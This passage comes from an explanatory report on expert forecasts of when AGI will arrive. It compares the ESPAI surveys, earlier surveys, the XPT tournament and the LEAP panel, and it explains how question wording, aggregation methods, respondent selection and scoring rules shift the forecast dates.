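The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same result whether you take it across probabilities or across years. Ben has both the middle probability for 2075, 50 percent, and the middle date for reaching 50 percent, 2075. The mean of the probabilities reaches 50 percent around 2080.

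### Which choices move the date?

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see which of these choices matter in practice, and found that the type of curve hardly matters. The combined result barely changed when he replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. It also changed little when he tried other standard distributions, or a measure of fit that penalises errors near 0 and 100 percent more heavily. He developed the flexible curves himself and they are proprietary, so he had no obvious motive to play down their effect. A badly fitted curve can still misrepresent what a particular respondent believes.

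Replacing the mean with the median makes more difference, mostly at the ends of the curve. For HLMI and FAOL taken separately, the 50 percent dates stay close to the published ones. But the median is lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Carla. The effect is largest for FAOL, where opinion is polarised. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves are close to zero and many others are close to 100 percent, so an average of 40 or 50 percent describes hardly any of them.

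Pooling the two questions moves the midpoint more than any other choice. HLMI concerns every task and FAOL every occupation, but Adamczewski argues that they are two wordings of one question. He pooled the answers, giving each question equal weight, and took the median. The pooled curve reaches 50 percent in 2073.

| Curve from the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
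| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(These are Adamczewski's figures. For FAOL, Grace and colleagues give 2116 as the 50 percent date.)

Pooling puts the midpoint 26 years later than the well-known HLMI date and about 40 years earlier than the FAOL date. Although pooling adds many later answers, the pooled curve reaches 80 percent seven years before the HLMI curve, because using the median keeps very distant dates from lowering the curve.

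The way articles report the survey gives a good practical reason for pooling. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Someone who has heard that "AI researchers expect AGI by 2047" has heard the earlier of two answers and probably doesn't know that the other exists.

But 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that disagree, and it depends on giving them equal weight, so it shouldn't replace 2047 as the date researchers expect. Counting every answer equally would make the date earlier, because more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. If respondents understood the two questions differently, the pooled curve isn't a forecast of any single event. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that the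 median is better than the mean.

He is much more confident that the results should show how widely people disagree. The middle half of respondents' estimates of the chance of automating everything ranged from 1 to 60 percent by 2048 and from 25 to 100 percent by 2103. The shaded band around the average in the published graphs is easy to misread. It shows how far the average might have moved if the survey had reached other researchers, so it narrows as the sample grows. The band for 2023 is narrower than the one for 2022 because nearly four times as many people took part, not because they agreed more. A band wide enough to contain 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

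### The dates from 2012 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 predates ESPAI and used a simpler method. They asked for the years in which HLMI would reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and reported the middle answer to each. They wrote to four groups, with very different response rates:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
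| Participants in conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% |

People who attend AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but 42 percent of those who answered. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that the median respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. These respondents expected HLMI much sooner than the ESPAI respondents of 2016 did. This may be partly because Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard than ESPAI's.

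ESPAI has kept its main questions almost unchanged since 2016, so its editions are easier to compare with one another.

| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by one year. It then moved by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for a 10 percent chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The FAOL date became 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The larger pool of 2023 doesn't seem to explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the newly added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

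Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. On average, the 50 percent dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and eleven moved later. Most of the tasks were expected within about ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the 13-year shift for HLMI suggests that researchers changed their general outlook more than their view of what AI would do next.

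The 2023 edition also approached the timing indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another 20 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042, which is close to the direct HLMI forecast and about 70 years earlier than the one for FAOL. This method assumes a constant speed, though most respondents said progress had accelerated during their careers.

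AI Impacts ran a fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* appears to summarize the results, and the rest of its title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought," suggests that the expected dates have moved earlier again. At least one of the estimates already looks far too late. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median estimate for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. So even the newest edition reflects researchers' views from before two years of very fast progress.

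### What the survey gives for 2065 and 2075

Some of the raw answers from October 2023 fall close to 2065 and 2075, so we can read them without a fitted curve. Respondents asked the fixed-years question gave HLMI a median chance of 50 percent within 40 years, by 2063, and a mean of 55 percent. On the fixed-probabilities question, the median respondent expected the chance to reach 90 percent in 50 years, which is 2073.

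The probabilities for FAOL are much lower. The fixed-years respondents gave it a median chance of 10 percent by 2073, and a mean of 25 percent. For the fixed-probabilities respondents, the median year was 2063 for a 10 percent chance and 2093 for a 50 percent chance.

For the combined curves, the probabilities for 2065 and 2075 have to come from interpolation between the published points. The results are rough, probably to within a few percentage points:

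| Curve | By 2065 | By 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean (2023) | 65% | 70% |
| FAOL, mean (2023) | 28% | 33% |
| Both questions pooled, median (2023) | 40% | 52% |

None of these curves matches a forecast of 30 percent by 2065 and 60 percent by 2075. The FAOL curve is close for 2065 but far too low for 2075. The pooled curve is closest overall, but it rises only 12 points between 2065 and 2075, compared with 30 in the forecast. A survey would produce such a steep rise only if most respondents expected AGI in roughly the same decade, and in 2023 they were far from agreeing on one.

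## How much do wording and choice of respondents matter?

Some of the disagreement in ESPAI comes from differences between the questions rather than between the respondents. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on AGI unstable rather than divided, because similar researchers give very different answers to slightly different questions. Respondents were assigned questions at random, so we can measure how much the wording matters. The effect of who responds is harder to measure, because nobody knows what the researchers who ignored the invitation think.

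### Tasks or occupations?

The largest wording effect is the 69-year gap between the HLMI date of 2047 and the FAOL date of 2116. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

The order of the two dates is also odd. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, explains that Katja Grace, who leads the survey, meant "task" to include whole occupations, each counted as one complicated task. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so HLMI can't arrive before FAOL.

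The two groups reached the final question by different routes. People in the FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for that. Only then did AI Impacts ask them about all occupations. The HLMI group had instead been thinking about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers at each step:

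| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 |
| Surgeon's job | 30 |
| AI researcher's job | 50 |
| A job among the last to become automatable | 100 |
| Every job (FAOL) | 90 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 |

According to these medians, machines will be able to do every task ten years before they can do an AI researcher's job. The FAOL group's own answers are also inconsistent, since they imply that every job will become automatable ten years before one of the last jobs does.

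Carelessness probably plays some part. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully, and the whole 2023 survey took a median of about 16 minutes. But carelessness alone would scatter the answers in both directions. Since all three surveys put FAOL decades later, something must have pushed the careless answers the same way.

Another difference is that AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. This is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two groups, because they disagreed even about the first ten years, when there is little time for a disaster. The mean probability for that period was 18 percent for HLMI and 6 percent for FAOL. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to expect at least a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science by 2033.

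Respondents may also have answered the FAOL question by thinking about when employers will replace people. The instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption came early in the set of questions. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, the last question is in how many years "do you expect full automation of labor", which sounds like a question about the economy. Sarma and colleagues, who had far longer to study the definition, still took it to require deployment. But the survey respondents also expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job within ten years, which is very soon if they were thinking of a whole industry replacing its drivers. This explanation would also mean that they expected employers to keep hiring people for more than half a century after machines can do everything better and more cheaply.

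The word "task" offers a better explanation. Respondents are more likely to have taken it to mean something narrow and well specified than to have taken it to mean mental work only. In 2023, they expected AI to carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper before HLMI, but to do the whole job of an AI researcher only after it. They seem to think that a job includes responsibilities that nobody could write down as a list of tasks. The post also gives the meaning of "task" as the most likely explanation. Some respondents may have thought only of mental work, but this can't explain much of the gap, because AI research is desk work and they still put it later than HLMI. When Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that the 2023 respondents expected to be among the last to go, the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77.

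The questions people answered first probably add to this. Thinking through particular jobs reminds people of obstacles, and a person who has just put the last job 100 years away can hardly say that all jobs will be automatable in 40. The 2016 medians of 100 and 90 years suggest that people kept their FAOL answers close to the number they had just given. The HLMI group, in contrast, had just considered tasks that they mostly expected within a decade. The post proposes checking whether people who happened to get harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI, and asking some people about both HLMI and FAOL.

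The FAOL answers are the more considered ones if going through the jobs reminded people of real difficulties, but not if it only gave them a large number to stay close to. On the 2023 curves, choosing one set of answers over the other changes the probability by 37 percentage points for both 2065 and 2075.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Fixed-probabilities questions ask for the year when HLMI reaches a given probability, and fixed-years questions ask for its probability by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both. In 2023, the people who named years put the 50 percent point for HLMI in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it in 2057. The well-known date of 2047 combines the two groups, which were almost the same size.

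No respondent answered both versions, but the medians show how one person's answers could be inconsistent. Ana, the invented researcher from the previous section, gave the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question. Suppose AI Impacts also asked her the fixed-years question, and she again gave the median answers.

| HLMI within | Ana's curve when she names years | Ana's answers when she gives probabilities |
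|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 82% | 50% |

After answering the first version, Ana would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if HLMI arrives within 20 years. She would then sell it back for 30 cents after answering the second, losing 20 cents whether or not HLMI arrives. Her two sets of answers differ by 32 percentage points for the 40-year horizon, which ends in 2066 if she answers at the end of 2026.

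AI Impacts also found this pattern for most of the jobs and tasks it asked about in 2016, and earlier when it tried the questions on online workers. One plausible reason is that each version suggests an answer. Asking people for the year in which the chance reaches 90 percent may lead them to assume that there is one. They can write "never", which AI Impacts then enters as 100 million years, but most will look for a date. People asked for the chance within ten years can write zero, as at least half of the fixed-years group did for FAOL.

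*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, notes that earlier forecasting research had found the same difference but had not established which version is more accurate. ESPAI therefore averages the two. This is reasonable when there is no evidence either way, but the 2047 date then depends on how many people got each version. If everyone had named years, it would have been 2040.

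### Assuming that nothing goes wrong

AI Impacts told the HLMI group to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," so the HLMI curve describes a world in which nothing serious interrupts research. A nuclear war or a pandemic much worse than COVID would clearly count as a disruption. Strict regulation or a deliberate pause in AI development is less clear, because the rest of science would continue, but anyone who reads the instruction broadly will assume that neither of these happens.

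The assumption hardly matters for 2030. It matters much more for 2075, because there are 49 years in which something could go wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year brings a 1 percent chance of a disruption that stops AI research until after 2075. If the forecast of 30 percent by 2065 and 60 percent by 2075 assumes no disruption, the real probabilities are lower:

| AGI by the end of | If nothing disrupts research | With a 1% yearly chance of disruption |
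|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 2065 | 30% | 25% |
| 2075 | 60% | 44% |

The 2075 figure falls by 16 points because half of its probability lies in the final decade, after about 40 years in which a disruption could have happened. A disruption that only delayed research by a few years would lower the figure less. But the calculation treats disruption as unrelated to AI, and governments are most likely to restrict AI when it is advancing quickly or has just done serious harm. A pause would then tend to come when AGI was otherwise close, which would make the reduction larger.

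People who quote the survey often leave out the condition. 80,000 Hours, for example, gives the 2047 date without it. (The Forecasting Research Institute reworded a LEAP result after a complaint about a similar omission, described in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.) We also don't know how many respondents took the condition into account. The former AI Impacts employee doubts that most of them read the questions that closely. If they ignored it, their answers already allow for wars and bans, so a reader who lowers the figures to account for those risks will count them twice.

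### Who answers the survey?

Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If those who didn't respond hold different views, the published averages could differ a lot from the averages for everyone contacted. Respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 55 percent within 40 years. If nonrespondents would have given an average of 40 percent, the average for everyone contacted would be about 42 percent.

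Grace and colleagues checked for such a difference by using public career information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66 percent as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those who had studied in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

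An imbalance distorts the result only if the underrepresented group has different expectations, and these groups mostly didn't. The exception was people who took their first degree in Asia, who expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39 percent of the respondents whose region is known, but would have made up about 46 percent if they had responded at the same rate as everyone else. Correcting for this would make the average date less than a year earlier.

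Career data can't show whether people with strong opinions about AGI were more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues have some indirect evidence that such people didn't dominate. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI will arrive. Of the people who opened the survey, 15 percent left without answering anything, but 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished. These figures make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule out a moderate one, since someone can hold a firm view about AGI without having thought about it a great deal.

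### Differences between groups

Seniority seems to matter little. In both 2016 and 2023, neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the expected date of HLMI. But the 2023 comparison by years in the field used groups of only 36 to 65 people, so it could have missed a difference of several years in the expected date.

Region mattered far more in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* puts the 50 percent date for HLMI 30 years away for researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America. For the two largest national groups, China and the United States, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Forecasts from the two regions differed by less than six months for truck driving, about ten years for surgeons and retail salespeople, and 64 years for full automation. The groups had similar expectations for the near future and differed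 mainly about later decades, for which nobody had much evidence. Many of the researchers from Asia worked elsewhere by then, so where they worked can't fully explain the difference.

Toby Walsh ran a survey soon afterwards with a very similar question, so we can use it to compare fields. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* summarises it, and the table shows Walsh's results beside those from ESPAI.

| Groups compared | Survey | Gap in the 50% date for HLMI |
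|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia / in North America | ESPAI 2016 | 44 years |
| Studied in Asia / anywhere else | ESPAI 2023 | 11 years |
| AI experts (2061) / robotics experts (2065) | Walsh 2017 | 4 years |
| AI experts (2061) / non-experts (2039) | Walsh 2017 | 22 years |
| Authors at the two original conferences / at the added venues only | ESPAI 2023 | 3 months |

Different kinds of AI expert gave similar dates, but in 2017 the non-experts expected HLMI much sooner. The regional gap seems to have shrunk by 2023, but the two rows aren't quite comparable because the second compares Asia with all other regions combined.

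How a survey finds its respondents can matter as much as their field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040. It says they were mostly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. They also answered later than the ESPAI respondents, after more progress in AI, so only part of the 17-year difference between 2030 and 2047 is due to who they were.

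### Do people who work on AI have a reason to exaggerate?

Leaders of AI companies have the most obvious motive to give early dates for AGI, and their dates are the earliest. In early 2025 they were predicting AGI in two to five years. 80,000 Hours points out that they need to raise money, and that people who doubt AGI rarely run such companies. But it notes that they see new models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

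ESPAI largely avoids this problem. It is anonymous, few of its respondents run AI companies, and it underrepresents people in industry. Its respondents may be biased in the other direction, towards thinking their own work unusually hard to automate. They named computing and mathematical jobs most often as the last to be automated, and the question they skipped most often was about automating AI researchers. But they also know the difficulties of that work better than anyone.

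Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers are concerned about the wording of the survey's questions and about money from Open Philanthropy and other funders that promote effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. Grace replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that such surveys are easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. She also finds that people who had hardly thought about the social impact of advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction or similar disaster, 5 percent, as the whole sample. This is good evidence that worried respondents didn't produce the risk figure, but it doesn't show whether they affected the predicted dates.

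### Are the answers still worth having?

A critic in the forum thread *Does the AI survey paper say experts are biased in any direction?* thinks the inconsistencies are the survey's main finding. The critic argues that the two incompatible dates show that researchers' opinions are "not a decent guide to what's going to happen," and that the abstract hides this by listing the dates one after the other. The former AI Impacts employee, who would round "AGI by 2116" to "maybe never", says only that they can't tell whether the median researcher expects AGI in the foreseeable future.

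Grace and colleagues accept that when trivial changes in wording produce large changes in the answers, even the average answer may be a poor guide. But they argue that the average of many rough guesses can be quite accurate, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to guess. Grace adds that governments have to act on some view of the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

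Averaging more answers doesn't remove the effects of wording, because they push most people the same way. It only removes errors that point in different directions, such as one person's optimism and another's gloom. If AI Impacts surveyed 20,000 researchers, it would know very precisely how they answer the question about tasks, but their answer to the question about jobs might still be 69 years later.

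Trends are more reliable than levels, because a constant bias cancels out when editions are compared. With the most extreme answers excluded, Grace and colleagues found that the average wait for a 50 percent chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023 among people who got the fixed-probabilities version. The confidence interval runs from 8 to 17 years, so researchers did change their minds. Even the longer of the two 2023 waits, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. But a probability for 2065 or 2075 also depends on the level of the curve, and comparing editions can't correct a bias in that level.

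## How do structured panels and forecasting tournaments work?

Survey respondents usually answer alone and quickly, and nobody rewards them for being careful. Structured methods try to improve forecasts by showing people one another's reasons, giving more weight to those with good records, or paying for accuracy. Each of these is harder to do for AGI than for most subjects.

### Two older methods

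Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for military questions on which there was little data. A coordinator sends the same questions to a group of experts, who never meet and don't know who gave which answer. Each expert returns an estimate with reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the arguments of people with unusual views. The experts revise their estimates or explain why they won't, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing. The final median is the group's forecast.

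Anonymity makes it easier for panel members to change their minds and harder for a famous or talkative member to dominate. In one of the first exercises, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers initially ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody knows whether the right number was near that range. People converge when they learn from each other's arguments, but also when they get tired of defending an odd answer, and you can't tell from the final numbers which happened.

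The mathematician Roger Cooke took a different approach, called the classical model, which involves testing the experts before combining their answers. Each expert answers the real questions and some "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For every question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

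If there are 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Of two invented experts, Dana gets 1, 10, 8 and 1, while Eli gets 5, 5, 4 and 6. Eli's range missed the true answer 11 times, when it should have missed about twice. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the ideal pattern by at least as much through luck alone. It is 0.97 for Dana and about 0.00001 for Eli.

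Experts also get an information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrow. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Eli's ranges may be much narrower than Dana's, but a higher information score can't make up for a calibration score tens of thousands of times lower.

Scientists have used Cooke's model for volcanic eruptions, nuclear accidents and melting ice sheets. Suitable seed questions are harder to find for AGI. They should test the same skill as the real question, but the AI questions with known answers mostly concern things like benchmark scores a year or two ahead. A forecaster's answers to these questions also tend to be right or wrong together. Someone who expected language models to improve quickly after 2022 would have done well on many of them for that one reason,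 so 20 questions would provide much less evidence of skill than 20 independent tests.

Forecasting tournaments use a simpler version of Cooke's idea, in which past accuracy decides who takes part. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The questions in both were mostly geopolitical.

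### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had rounds, like Delphi, but the participants could argue with one another directly. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked from June to October 2022, in four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams.
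4. The teams read summaries of other teams' debates and made their final forecasts.

Participants could win prizes for accuracy and also for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists, Hadshar gives these median answers:

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
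| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The tournament had 169 participants, but only about a dozen experts answered this question, and most of them specialised in fields other than AI, such as nuclear weapons or biological risks. If two or three of them had answered differently, the median could have changed a lot. More superforecasters answered, but they knew less about AI.

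Tournament participants also predicted when an "advanced AI" able to pass a list of tests would exist. The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90 percent interval from 2035 to 2120. The median expert said 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave dates between 2028 and 2040 for similar lists.

The forecasters still disagreed after months of discussion. On the Bostrom question, the spread (standard deviation) of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 42 percent over the tournament. The spread among the AI experts tripled, but with only five experts, one person changing their mind could cause that. In their written reasons, people who gave early dates cited the recent progress of language models and scaling laws, the regular improvement that comes from training larger models on more data. People who gave later dates expected the last part to be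 the hardest, or thought that training data would run short, that governments would slow AI down, or that a war or other disaster would interrupt progress. Some also noted that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had been poor.

The discussions didn't make people's answers consistent either. After the tournament, 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50 percent chance by 2070, but 38 percent agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years," or by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36 and 61 percent. The two extra years can't explain gaps that large. Nobody was paid for these later answers, and people are often more willing to agree with a statement than to put a number on it.

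The XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The gap between the two groups is still informative because they disagreed even after seeing the same arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on those questions, so there is no reason so far to prefer either group's AGI dates on the basis of its record.

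### Paying for answers that nobody can check yet

Prizes for accuracy work badly over long periods. At 5 percent interest, $100 payable at the end of 2075 is worth about $9 today, and many participants won't be alive to collect it. For its long-range questions, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say.

Suppose forecasters are split into two groups, and each person is scored on how close they come to the other group's median. Dana doesn't know what the other group will say about AGI by 2075, but she knows that its members have the same evidence, are thinking hard, and are trying to predict her own group's answer. Unless she has a particular reason to think they will get it wrong, her best guess at their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. Because her score depends only on the other group's forecasts,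 the organisers can pay her within weeks.

The method fails when Dana thinks she knows better than the other group. If she believes the chance is 60 percent but expects the other group to say 35, she earns the most by writing 35. Reciprocal scoring rewards effort, but not knowledge that the other group lacks. Prizes for persuasive arguments help because they give Dana a motive to share what she knows and move the other group towards 60. But the method can't correct a mistake that both groups share. If everyone starts from the same well-known survey date, they can all predict one another accurately and still be wrong.

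Under panel resolution, a panel's vote settles whether AGI exists. Organisers still can't score a forecast of the panel's 2065 vote until 2065, unless they combine panel resolution with something like reciprocal scoring.

### A panel that answers every month

The XPT was a single event, so it can't show how its participants' views have changed since. The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025 to follow one panel for three years. The panel has 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

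The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues explain that the institute chose prominent people of the kind policymakers would be most likely to consult. The results are therefore a useful summary of the advice a government might get, but prominent people may not think like the rest of the field. The panel doesn't represent any population, so it doesn't have ESPAI's problem of including only a small, self-selected part of a known one.

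Panelists answer a new set of questions, called a wave, each month. For each quantity, they usually give three values: a middle estimate, a low one that they think the true figure has a 25 percent chance of falling below, and a high one that they think it has a 25 percent chance of exceeding. They also explain their answers. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 16 minutes for ESPAI's respondents in 2023. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words. The superforecasters wrote more, and nearly half of their explanations were over 100 words.

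Because panelists give ranges, Murphy and colleagues could separate individual experts' uncertainty, which made up about 49 percent of the total variation, from disagreement between experts, which made up 51 percent. Even if you knew which expert to trust, about half of the variation would remain. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy gave similar forecasts, so the disagreement isn't mainly between professions.

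The panel's main AGI forecast, from wave 8 in April and May 2026, was an 80 percent chance before 2100, with a midpoint of 2050 if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for a range. Assuming that most panelists eventually agree that AGI exists, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that they will agree by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2065 is about 60 percent. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier midpoint of 2047.

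In the XPT, superforecasters expected AI to advance much more slowly than the experts did, but in wave 8 their forecast was three years earlier than the experts'. The questions and many of the participants were different, so this doesn't prove that any particular superforecaster changed their mind. Wave 8 gives better evidence elsewhere, because the institute repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale it used, 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Differences in wording or participants can't explain this change, because the same people answered the same question. The shift was small,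 and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

The next two waves didn't update the AGI dates. Wave 9, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was about catastrophes, crime and government. Its median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could delay AGI. Wave 10, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ended in early July 2026 and covered possible benefits. LEAP's AGI dates therefore predate GPT-6 Astra and the argument about whether it was AGI.

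### A share of votes is not a probability

Panel resolution led to a mistake in LEAP's first report, published in November 2025. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress through 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The report presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

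The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) compares this to an election. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55 percent chance of winning. If every poll has put him at 55 percent, his chance may be close to 100 percent.

An example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose an expert thinks that there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects 85 percent of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she expects 20 percent of them to choose "rapid" anyway, because people will judge the same events differently. The average share she should expect is:

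0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

But the share she thinks most likely is 20 percent, since she doesn't expect rapid progress. She could reasonably write either 35 or 20, and neither matches her probability of 23 percent. The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored the squared error, which makes 35 the best answer. If it had scored the distance between the forecast and the result, the best answer would have been 20. Few people would work this out during a long survey.

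You can't work backwards from the answer to the belief either. Three experts with very different views of AI could all answer 23 percent:

| Believed chance of rapid progress | Expected "rapid" votes if it happens | Expected "rapid" votes if it doesn't | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The share and the probability are the same in the middle row, where the panel is unanimous and always right. The other two experts trust the panel less, so their answers reflect their views of the panel as much as their views of AI.

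We don't know which question the panelists answered. The description of the scenarios was more than three pages long, and titotal notes that at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. If most panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report was accidentally close to right.

By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, saying that they wanted one they could score and that a direct question about "rapid" progress might have no agreed answer in 2030. They also argued that the panel as a whole deserves more trust than any one member, and that the error didn't affect the report's main findings. Scoring is a good reason to ask about the panel, but it doesn't justify leaving out the direct question.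 titotal suggests asking experts both what they think will happen and what they think the panel will say.

The critics also complained that the slow scenario already required a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expects less has to choose "slow" anyway, and may see the middle scenario as the normal one. One of the report's authors replied that other panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected that the institute's summary of a later wave left out the nuance in the full results.

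Wave 8's AGI question avoids the worst of this problem because panelists estimate a real probability, the chance that more than half of the panel will agree. But their answers still combine the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that a panel would recognise it. A panelist who thinks AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and that a panel would then have a 90 percent chance of recognising it, should answer 81 percent. The question also can only be settled if a panel still exists, and the institute planned LEAP for only three years.

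### How Metaculus combines its forecasts

Metaculus lets anyone forecast. On a question about dates, each forecaster draws a curve showing how likely they think each date is. They can change it whenever they like, and once the question is settled, they score points for having put a high probability on what happened.

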